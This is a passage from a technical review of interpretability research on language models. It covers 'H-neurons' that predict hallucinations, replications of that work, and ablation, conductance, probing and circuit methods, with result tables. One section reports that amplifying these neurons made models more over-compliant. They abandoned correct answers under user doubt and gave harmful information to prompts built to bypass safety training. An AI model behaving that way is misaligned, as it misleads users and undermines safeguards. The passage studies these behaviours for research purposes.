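The choice of penalty matters more for the interpretation. Gao and colleagues tried several strengths and chose the one that maximised the sum of the regression's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA, the source of the questions, with the selected neurons suppressed. The size of the set therefore depends partly on how well the model performs without those neurons. If suppressing the H-neurons does little harm on TriviaQA, this isn't independent evidence that they are specific to hallucinations, because the procedure favoured sets that do little harm when suppressed.

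### How well do H-neurons predict false answers?

The selected neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons in a model. In Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, they numbered about 35 out of 348,160. For comparison, Gao and colleagues also fitted classifiers to the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They tested both kinds of classifier on trivia questions (TriviaQA), open-ended web questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ), and questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, first for the selected neurons and then for the random ones.

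| Model | Selected per 1,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
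| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random ones by 14 to 20 percentage points. They also did better on web questions and biomedical questions, although the regression was trained only on trivia. In these tests, the researchers used a single response per question, which is harder to classify than the consistent answers in the training data.

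Llama-3.1-8B is an exception on invented things, where its selected neurons did worse than random ones. If half the responses in this test were truthful, the classifier's 43.1% accuracy means it flagged truthful responses as false more often than it flagged false ones. This result doesn't support the paper's description of the method as robust across all these settings.

The invented questions may also test something different from the others. If a question is about a medicine that doesn't exist, the only truthful responses are to say so or to decline to answer. A classifier could therefore succeed by distinguishing answers from refusals, without detecting anything about false facts.

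Gao and colleagues also applied the same classifiers to the base models, the versions from before companies train them to follow instructions. The classifiers still ranked false answers above correct ones more often than chance, with an AUROC above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. Instruction training had changed the weights of the H-neurons less than those of the average neuron. They conclude that these neurons originate in the first phase of training. This is plausible, but they compared the classifiers with random guessing rather than with random neurons, and random neurons already did better than guessing on the instruction-trained models.

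### What happened when the researchers scaled the neurons?

To test whether H-neurons influence behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0, which switches the neurons off, and 3 while the model generated its response. A neuron's CETT value rises almost in proportion to this factor, because one neuron contributes very little to a layer's output.

They measured four kinds of what they call over-compliance, which means going along with a user at the expense of truth or safety:

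- The model answers a question with a false premise, for example about the colour of a cat's feathers.
- It adopts false information from the prompt.
- It abandons a correct answer when the user expresses doubt.
- It gives harmful information in response to a prompt designed to get around its safety training.

In general, all four behaviours became more common as the factor increased. The average increase was somewhat steeper in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. But on some tests, compliance temporarily fell at intermediate factors, and in Gemma-3-4B the tendency to give in to doubt rose and then declined. The authors suspect that strong amplification pushes the model into states that never occurred in training.

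These results suggest that the neurons affect more than factual recall. However, the paper doesn't report scaling random neurons in the same way, so part of the effect could come from disturbing the model in general. A model made less reliable this way might also be more likely to abandon a correct answer.

None of the four tests measures how often the model gives false answers to ordinary questions. The regression selected neurons that predict false answers, but the experiments changed compliance. The authors connect the two by arguing that a model hallucinates because it tries to satisfy the user's wish for an answer, but the experiments did not test this explanation directly.

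### Five tests of the selection

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeated the analysis on Gemma-3-4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. It proposes five tests that a study should report before claiming to have located a behaviour in particular neurons:

1. *Correlation.* It is a warning sign if more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selection.
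2. *Stability.* Resample the training data at least five times, repeat the selection each time, and compare the sets. The measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. An average below 0.7 is a warning sign.
3. *Another penalty.* Fit the regression again with an L2 penalty and take equally many neurons with the largest coefficients. Less than 50% overlap with the L1 selection is a warning sign.
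4. *Random neurons.* Scale the selected neurons and compare the effect with that of scaling equally many random neurons from the same layers.
5. *Other data and models.* Repeat the selection on other datasets and models, and count the neurons that recur.

The thresholds are the authors' own rules of thumb, as they acknowledge.

The detection result replicated. On TriviaQA, the regression selected 9 of Gemma's 348,160 neurons and reached an AUROC of 0.811. It reached 0.974 with 8 neurons on biomedical questions, but only 0.628 with 4 neurons on web questions.

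The paper claims that its results on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed those of the original study, but it compares different quantities. Its own figures are the AUROC minus 0.5 (0.311 on TriviaQA, for example), while the original figures are the accuracy of the selected neurons minus that of random neurons. The paper also attributes the original figures to a different family of models, although 0.149, 0.150 and 0.110 exactly match the differences for Gemma-3-4B in the table above.

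Gao and colleagues also excluded questions that the model declined to answer, whereas the re-examination counted refusals as incorrect answers. Its "hallucinated" class can therefore include questions the model always refused, so the regression may partly detect refusals.

These are the results of the first three tests for Gemma. The TriviaQA column comes from a separate run, which selected 10 neurons instead of 9.

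| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Of these, correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average Jaccard similarity between resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Of the selected neurons, also among the top L2 neurons | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The correlated neurons are the 19 of 22 mentioned in the previous section. The paper doesn't report the same figure for random neurons, so H-neurons may be no more correlated than neurons in general. But because of how L1 chooses among correlated neurons, it could still have selected others instead.

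The selection of neurons is more stable than a comparison with the 0.7 threshold suggests. A Jaccard similarity of 0.47 means that two sets of ten neurons share about six, whereas two random sets of ten from 348,160 would almost never share any. The selection is therefore far from arbitrary, but about four of the ten neurons change when the training questions change.

Only 3 of the 22 neurons also rank near the top under an L2 penalty, so selecting the largest coefficients with that penalty would give an almost entirely different list of hallucination neurons.

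The fifth test found some neurons that were selected more than once. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections share four neurons, and the TriviaQA and NQ-Open selections share one. BioASQ and NQ-Open share none, so no neuron appears in all three. One neuron in layer 16 was selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma, and again for BioASQ in MedGemma. The authors suggest it as a target for further experiments, but add that it may only represent a larger group of similar neurons.

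The classifiers transferred better than the lists of neurons. The one fitted to NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the selections for these two datasets have no neurons in common, so different neurons must carry some of the same information. The thresholds transferred less well. The BioASQ classifier had an AUROC of 0.646 on NQ-Open, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 0.500. It ranked the answers somewhat better than chance, but its yes-or-no decisions were no better than chance and would need a new threshold to be useful.

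The paper concludes that hallucinations have been detected but not localised. Detection requires only that the selected neurons predict false answers on new questions. Localisation is a claim about these neurons in particular, so it fails if a different set predicts equally well. Detection is enough for warning users about doubtful answers, but repairing the model by editing neurons requires knowing which ones to edit.

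### Did suppression do more than chance?

The fourth test matters most for claims about causes, but the paper's conclusion is stronger than the evidence from this test. The researchers multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by 0 or 2 and measured the share of questions the model answered correctly. Each condition had 500 questions and five runs with different random seeds.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
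|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

The paper reports that suppressing the selected neurons had a significant effect that random neurons did not reproduce. In Gemma, however, intervening on random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the selected ones, a difference of five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as intervening on the selected ones, but in the opposite direction.

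The reported p-values don't test this difference. They come from McNemar's test, which the researchers used to compare the model under suppression with the unchanged model. The test uses only the questions whose result changed, and checks whether more of them changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A significant result therefore shows that suppression had an effect, but not that the effect was larger than that of suppressing random neurons. The researchers also report only one figure per model for random neurons, and don't say how much it varies between random sets.

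The p-values may be too small. For MedGemma, the average difference of 0.9 points is only four or five questions out of 500. A difference that small in a single run could hardly produce the reported p-value of 0.026, so the test probably combined the five runs. If the runs used the same questions, their results are not independent, just as patches from the same woman are not independent in the breast-cancer data.

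Accuracy fell in both models when these neurons were switched off, which is also surprising, because it should have risen if the neurons caused false answers. The models may have become less compliant and declined to answer more often, which would count as an error here. This would fit the idea of over-compliance, but the paper doesn't report refusals separately. It also doesn't test whether suppression harms the models' other abilities, and its authors name that test as the most important next step.

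### Do the neurons work in other subjects?

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) selected neurons separately for general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and software vulnerabilities. They used 1,000 questions per subject and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their procedure differs slightly from the original because their contribution measure does not divide by the layer's output.

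The average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject but fell to 0.563 when a classifier was applied to a different subject. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.70 to 0.72, and worst to and from software vulnerabilities. Even within a subject, the selection of neurons was only moderately stable. With different random seeds, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.467, almost the same as for Gemma on TriviaQA.

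Some classifiers did much worse than chance on another subject. In one model, a classifier fitted to software questions had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions. The authors interpret this as a sign that neurons associated with errors in one subject are associated with correct answers in another.

A simpler explanation is that the classifier may be detecting which answer the model gives, not whether that answer is wrong. Several of these tasks have only two or three possible answers, such as whether a piece of code is vulnerable or whether an action is wrong. If a model says "yes" too often on one task and "no" too often on another, a classifier that only detects "yes" would predict errors on the first task and correct answers on the second. Calling every wrong answer a hallucination makes this explanation hard to rule out, because misjudging the tone of a financial report is different from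 inventing a fact.

This may also explain why transfer looked better in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. All three of its datasets ask for short factual answers, so its classifiers only had to transfer to new sets of questions, not to a new kind of task.

Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the activations of the selected neurons in three of the models, using 200 new questions per subject. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers within a subject by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06. Neither change was significant. They conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination, but changing so few of them is not enough to control it.

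### Are a few hundred random neurons just as good?

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, asked each of four models roughly 21,000 medical questions from four datasets. Three of the models specialise in medicine, and the fourth is Llama-3.1-8B. They used one layer at a single token position around the start of the answer, whereas the original study used all neurons throughout the answer, so their study extends the original rather than strictly replicating it.

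They ranked the neurons of the layer by how well each one separated correct from false answers on its own, then fitted a logistic regression to the top k neurons and another to k random ones. The top neurons did better only in small sets, mainly those below about 50 neurons, and the random sets did equally well at around 300. The advantage of H-neurons over random neurons in the original study may therefore depend on set size. Llama-3.1-8B had only about nine H-neurons, and nine random neurons are a weak baseline.

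The number of selected neurons also depends on the procedure. With an L1 penalty, Vankadaru and colleagues obtained 1,619 to 3,806 non-zero coefficients in a single layer, or 15% to 27% of its neurons. The re-examination of Gemma selected at most ten neurons from the whole model. The two studies differ in the number of questions, the neurons they include and possibly the scale of the data, all of which affect an L1 selection. The small number of H-neurons therefore results partly from how researchers set up the regression.

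The table gives the AUROCs. The last column is the AUROC of a classifier that scores each question only by which dataset it comes from, so every question in a dataset gets the same score. This column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's published error rates.

| Model | Best classifier | All neurons in the layer | 500 random neurons | Dataset only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.769 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
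| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

The last column is high because the error rates differ so much between datasets. PMC-LLaMA gave false answers to 75% of the questions in one dataset and 7% in another. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising the type of question, without detecting whether the answer is true. For PMC-LLaMA, the type of question alone gives almost the same AUROC as the neurons. Within each of its two largest datasets, where this shortcut isn't available, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

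This weakens the evidence from Meditron and PMC-LLaMA that the hallucination signal is spread over many neurons, since any few hundred neurons might well be able to distinguish an exam question from a question about a research abstract. The result for Llama is more convincing because its classifiers also worked within the individual datasets, with AUROCs from 0.785 to 0.974.

Another comparison shows that the identities of the selected neurons may mean little. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the neurons once by a raw activation value and once by CETT. The best AUROCs were nearly the same, but the two lists of the top 50 neurons shared only one to four.

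They also tried to reduce false answers by changing the activations of the selected neurons and along directions that combine many neurons. Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, none of these interventions did significantly better than the controls. Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Stronger interventions didn't help. Some of the tests were unlikely to detect an effect because they included fewer than 50 false answers, but there was no advantage in the larger tests either.

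### A more successful case: false citations

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, studied a narrower behaviour, errors in the scientific references that language models give. They asked models for references and checked the author, title, venue, year and identifier of each one against a database and the web. Author names were wrong most often. Even Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model they chose for the neuron analysis, got the authors right in only 13% of cases when asked for 15 references at a time.

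They then fed the references back into this model and searched its 1.77 million neurons for ones that predict errors in each field. They used an elastic net instead of a pure L1 penalty and combined it with stability selection, which repeats the fit on many random parts of the data and keeps the neurons that it selects consistently. This addresses two of the weaknesses that the five tests revealed in the H-neurons: arbitrary choices within correlated groups and dependence on a particular sample.

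Chen and colleagues report that amplifying the selected neurons produced more false citations, while suppressing them improved accuracy. Suppressing random neurons did not improve accuracy. Unlike the accuracy results for Gemma and MedGemma, these effects are in the direction one would expect if the neurons contributed to the errors.

Some of this success may be due to the narrow target. Separate classifiers on the model's layer outputs detected errors in their own field with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.92, but were close to chance on other fields, at 0.46 to 0.59. Even within a single reference, a wrong author and a wrong year left different patterns in these outputs. A regression that has to predict false answers of every kind may find only what those answers share in the training questions, such as uncertainty or style. Changing the neurons that reflect these shared features would not necessarily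 make the answers more accurate.

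## Does a neuron that predicts the output also produce it?

A regression on recorded activations shows which neurons vary with the target. Finding out whether a neuron affects the output requires changing its activation and measuring the output, or calculating the effect from the weights. These tests and the regression can give completely different results, even in networks with two or three hidden neurons.

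### Two small examples

In the earlier network, where h₃ copies h₁ but has outgoing weights of zero, the two neurons have the same activation for every input. Separate regressions on h₁ and h₃ therefore give the same coefficient, AUROC and p-value, however much data we use. But changing h₁ changes the log-odds, while changing h₃ has no effect on the output.

In another network, the log-odds for class 1 are h₁ + h₂ − 1. Both neurons have an activation of 2 for every class 1 input and 0 for every class 0 input, and the two classes are equally common.

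| Change | Log-odds, class 1 inputs | Log-odds, class 0 inputs | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1 | all correct |
| One neuron set to 0 | 1 | −1 | all correct |
| Both set to 0 | −1 | −1 | class 0 for every input |
| One neuron set to its mean, 1 | 2 | 0 | class 0 inputs undecided |
| Both set to their mean | 1 | 1 | class 1 for every input |

Each neuron alone predicts the class perfectly, and both contribute equally to the log-odds. Yet setting either one to zero changes no decision, although it lowers the probability of class 1 from 0.95 to 0.73 for inputs of that class. Someone who deleted one neuron at a time and counted errors would conclude that neither neuron is necessary.

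### Ablation and replacement

Ablation is the simplest causal measure, but its result can depend heavily on whether the analyst sets the activation to zero or to its mean. In the example, setting both neurons to zero puts every input in class 0, and setting both to their means puts every input in class 1.

Replacing neurons' activations with their mean can do more damage than replacing them with zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* when they deleted increasing numbers of filters from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One possible reason is that many ReLU neurons are inactive for most inputs, so zero is a common value for them and the mean is a rare one. Arora and colleagues mainly use the mean in language models, because zero may produce activations unlike any that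 normally occur.

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, replace a neuron's activation with its mean over the training data and record the change in each output separately. If yⱼ is the normal value of output j and zⱼ its value after the replacement, the neuron's effect on that output over n inputs is

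√( (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − zⱼ)² )

If the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, replacing a neuron's activation with its mean changes the output by the outgoing weight times the activation's distance from its mean. The effect therefore equals the absolute outgoing weight times the activation's standard deviation. This is the size of a standardised coefficient, but computed with the weight the network uses, so the unused copy h₃ gets zero. For neurons in earlier layers, the measure includes all the computation between the neuron and the output.

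Squaring removes the sign, so the measure doesn't show whether a neuron raises or lowers an output. Watanabe and colleagues used the measure to group neurons with similar roles. They trained a network on data from three independent smaller networks, and the groups they found largely matched those networks.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, propose a measure that covers one input at a time and keeps the sign. It compares the input x with a baseline x′ that contains no information, such as a black image. Let F be the network's output and y the activation of the neuron. The neuron's conductance is

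Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

where both derivatives are taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). As α goes from 0 to 1, this point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The formula looks complicated, but the calculation amounts to the following:

1. Move from the baseline to the input in many small steps.
2. At each step, multiply the change in the neuron's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation.
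3. Add up the products.

A simpler and more common score multiplies the neuron's activation by the slope at the input. This fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose the neuron's activation is y = 2x and the output is the smaller of y and 1. At x = 1, a slight change in y doesn't affect the output, so the simple score is 0, even though removing the neuron would lower the output from 1 to 0. The conductance is 1, because the steps between y = 0 and y = 1 each contribute. (The paper has "max" in this example where it should have "min".) The simple score can also be too high. If the output is ReLU(y − 1) and y is 1.1, the simple score is 1.1, but the output and the conductance are both only 0.1.

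The conductances of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. In the network with log-odds h₁ + h₂ − 1, suppose the baseline is a class 0 input and x is a class 1 input. The probability of class 1 rises from 0.27 to 0.95, and if both neurons rise together, each has a conductance of 0.34. Deleting one neuron lowers the probability by only 0.22, so the drops from deleting each neuron alone add up to about two thirds of the rise. Deleting a neuron after the other has been deleted lowers the probability by 0.46. The conductance is halfway between these two drops, so it divides the credit fairly between the neurons but doesn't accurately predict the effect of either deletion.

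Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier trained on ImageNet and on a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. They treated each convolutional filter as one unit and compared four scores. One of these, "internal influence", is the average slope along the path, without the change in activation.

| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, reviews | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
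|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Activation × slope | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

To compute the correlations, the researchers switched filters off one at a time and measured the change in the network's score for its answer. In the image network, the size of a filter's activation had almost no relation to this change. Activation times slope had the highest correlation, but the researchers discount this result because multiplying activation by slope is almost the same calculation as deleting a single filter. Their objection is reasonable, but it also means the test can't show that conductance is the better measure.

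They then switched off several filters per image, apparently in order of conductance. On average, switching off 3.7 of the 5,484 filters was enough to change the network's answer, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Switching off the top ten filters by internal influence changed the answer for only five images. The paper doesn't report this test for activation times slope, which would have been the more interesting comparison.

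The last two columns of the table come from a feature-selection test. For each of four sets of five ImageNet labels, the researchers chose the filters with the highest scores and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. This reverses the usual procedure, because it starts with filters that affect the output and tests whether they also predict the label. The filters did predict the label, and those selected by conductance predicted it best, but their lead over those selected by activation times slope shrank from 12 percentage points with 5 filters to 3 with 20.

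### Do class-selective neurons matter?

Before 2018, many researchers looked for neurons that respond to a single class or object and assumed that these neurons were important. Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption. For each neuron, they took the class with the highest average activation, μ_max, and the average over all other classes, μ_rest, and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

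A neuron whose average activation is 3 for one class and 1 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 1 if the neuron is active for only one class, and 0 if its average activation is the same for all classes.

They then deleted neurons one at a time and compared the damage with each neuron's selectivity. In a network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting selective filters tended to do less damage, although nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Selective filters were not especially important in a large ImageNet network either. Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective neurons might be harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers about how networks work. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as edges or textures.

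They also found that networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster as neurons were deleted than networks trained on true labels. Among 192 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, those that tolerated deletions better tended to have higher test accuracy (rank correlation 0.91).

A network can use a neuron even if deleting it has little effect. For example, both neurons in the network with log-odds h₁ + h₂ − 1 have a selectivity of 1, but deleting either one changes no decision. Averaging the effect of deletion over all classes can also hide serious damage to one of them.

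Zhou, Sun and colleagues demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), using AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. One filter in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Deleting another filter, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half the filters in this layer, deletion lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

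In these networks, selectivity predicted the loss of overall accuracy poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it predicted the largest loss in any single class well. The two papers' measurements therefore agree, and their disagreement is about which kind of loss matters.

The largest of 365 drops would be above zero even for an unimportant filter, so the result needs a comparison. Zhou and colleagues repeated the deletions with random directions, each a mixture of all the filters in a layer, and found that these hurt individual classes less than real filters did. They also deleted filters one after another, each time choosing the one that hurt a given class most. The average drop for that class was 28 points after five deletions and over 40 after ten, while deleting random filters made almost no difference. The paper doesn't mention using separate images to choose the filters and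 to measure the drop, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

In one test, they used logistic regression to predict which class would lose the most accuracy if a filter were removed. Its inputs were the correlations between the filter's activation and the network's predicted probability for each class. They fitted it to filters from three networks and tested it on filters from two others, trained from different random weights. It predicted the right class for 38% of the filters, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. A neuron's correlations with the outputs are therefore informative about its effect, but for most filters they did not identify the class that lost the most accuracy.

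A related argument concerns network dissection, which labels a unit by comparing the image regions that activate it with regions where people have marked an object. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best examples overlap by only about 30%, and that the overlap does not show whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles the object. The ablations by Zhou and colleagues partly answer the second objection, because removing units with more overlap tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for some class. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also both observes and manipulates units, and it connects individual units in a scene classifier to visual concepts that matter for particular scenes.

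*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out a further limit of ablation, which can test whether a trained network depends on its selective neurons but not whether it had to develop them to do well. Testing that requires changing the training. The paper attributes the conflicting results of earlier work to its reliance on single-unit ablation. One earlier study had found no benefit of selectivity when it deleted units one at a time, but signs of a benefit when it deleted them cumulatively, which suggests that the units were redundant.

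### Neurons that encode a property and neurons the model uses

The same problem arises when probing language models. Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking neurons by their importance for a grammatical attribute, such as tense or gender. They worked mainly with a multilingual version of BERT and ranked the 768 coordinates in each of layers 2, 7 and 12.

- LINEAR ranks neurons by the coefficients of a linear classifier, in a slightly modified version of linguistic correlation analysis.
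- GAUSSIAN assumes that activations follow a normal distribution for each label, and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves a classifier based on this assumption.
- PROBELESS uses the difference between a neuron's average activations for different labels, with no classifier.

Since a strong classifier can make a poor ranking look good, they paired each ranking with both the LINEAR and the GAUSSIAN classifier. The GAUSSIAN classifier was usually more accurate, but it also learned the random labels of the control task better, which suggests that it memorised individual words more. For small sets of neurons, the LINEAR classifier did better with neurons from the GAUSSIAN ranking than with those from its own, but its own ranking was better for large sets. The PROBELESS ranking usually came third.

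These results are about information that a classifier can extract. To find out which neurons BERT uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the activations and looked at the words the model predicted. Setting neurons to zero was uninformative because, in most cases, they could do this to about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. When they set 600 or 700 to zero, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation.

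They had more success when they shifted the activations toward a different label. To turn the present tense into the past, they changed each selected neuron's activation h to

h + α · (average for past − average for present)

where α falls from 8 for the top neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. A successful change turns "sleeps" into "slept", keeping the word and changing only its tense. With the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, as ranked by PROBELESS, the shift gave the intended kind of change in 37% of predictions. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero gave none.

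The table shows the share of successful changes at the point where adding more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | LINEAR | GAUSSIAN | PROBELESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
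| Spanish number, 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number, 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

GAUSSIAN had the most accurate classifier overall and the best ranking for small sets, but its neurons were usually the least effective at changing the output. PROBELESS was the weakest ranking for classifiers, yet its neurons were the most effective in five of the nine cases, and it never needed more neurons than the other two. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the neurons that encode a property overlap with those the model uses for it, but are not the same.

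The advantage of PROBELESS may come partly from how the test works. The shift moves each neuron by the difference between its averages, and PROBELESS ranks the neurons with the largest differences first. Its top neurons therefore move furthest, which would change the output more even if the model used all neurons equally. This problem affects the comparison between LINEAR and GAUSSIAN less, although LINEAR shares more of its top neurons with PROBELESS than GAUSSIAN does.

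### A hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues look for a circuit, a small set of neurons that is enough to produce a behaviour, and test it by changing all the other neurons. They don't use probes or labels for single neurons. Their main example is subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They measure the behaviour by m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

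Ablating each of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons would take too long, so they first estimate each neuron's contribution with an attribution method called RelP. It multiplies a neuron's activation, or the difference in its activation between two versions of a sentence, by the slope of m. To compute this slope, they replace the model's non-linear operations with linear approximations that are exact for the given sentence. RelP scores all the neurons in a single backward pass, whereas their version of integrated gradients, the method on which conductance is based, needs ten.

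They keep the neurons with the highest scores, set all others to their mean, and calculate

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

"No neurons" means that every neuron is set to its mean value. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but removes the circuit and keeps everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

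Both measures are necessary because neurons can be redundant. In the network with log-odds h₁ + h₂ − 1, let ablation set neurons to zero, and let m be 1 if the network assigns a class 1 input to class 1 and 0 otherwise. Neuron h₁ alone has a faithfulness of 1, because the decision stays correct without h₂. Its completeness is also 1, because h₂ alone produces the same decision. Only the pair has a completeness of 0.

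About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and with about 200, both measures were nearly perfect. A neuron used at two positions in the sentence counts as two. The researchers chose the neurons on 300 sentence pairs for each of four simple sentence patterns and tested them on 40 others. The rest of the model, including its attention heads, kept running, so these neurons don't do the whole task alone.

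Circuits built from the hidden neurons inside a layer were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the layer's output. The studies of BERT used coordinates of output vectors as neurons, which may be one reason so many of these neurons could be deleted without effect.

Single neurons can still have a large influence. Arora and colleagues gave the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. For the Dallas question, they picked 23 meaningful neurons by hand from 257 with high scores and sorted them into six groups. Changing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital, and changing any of the other groups except "state" also changed the top answer. They chose a separate multiplier between −4 and 4 for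 each group, so the results show what the groups can do but don't measure how strongly they normally act.

### What attribution adds to regression

A regression uses only the activations and the target. Attribution also uses the weights between the neuron and the output, through the slope of the output with respect to the neuron's activation. A copy of a neuron that the network doesn't use to compute the output therefore gets a score of zero. Attribution also gives a neuron a separate score for each input.

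Attribution, however, requires a quantity that the network itself computes, such as the score of a word. The truth of an answer is not such a quantity. Regression can still identify neurons that predict false answers, but they are only candidates for producing those answers, as the mostly unsuccessful interventions on hallucination-related neurons showed.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much the slope contributes. They looked for groups of neurons that are important together in Llama-3.1-8B, starting from the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for every prompt. In a separate experiment with a million prompts, they compared several scores by the share of prompts for which they found a working group:

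| Score | Prompts with a working group |
|---|---|
| Activation × slope | 9.94% |
| Slope only | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the outgoing weights | 2.74% |
| Activation only | 2.72% |
| Neurons shuffled between working groups | 2.91% |

The scores without a slope did no better than shuffled groups. One of these scores, the activation multiplied by the length of the outgoing weights, ranks the neurons in a layer in the same order as CETT, the measure of contribution used to find the H-neurons, because CETT is the same product divided by a number shared by every neuron in the layer. Ranking neurons by CETT on a single prompt is therefore a poor way to find the ones that produce the next word. This result does not directly test the H-neuron regression, which compares CETT values across many answers.

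Attribution is itself an approximation, since the slope describes only small changes. Shilov and colleagues therefore use it to find candidates, and then require each group to pass three tests on a new prompt:

1. Setting the group to zero changes the prediction of the next word substantially, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
2. Setting nearly all neurons in the same layers to zero also changes it by at least 0.7, so the layers matter for this prompt.
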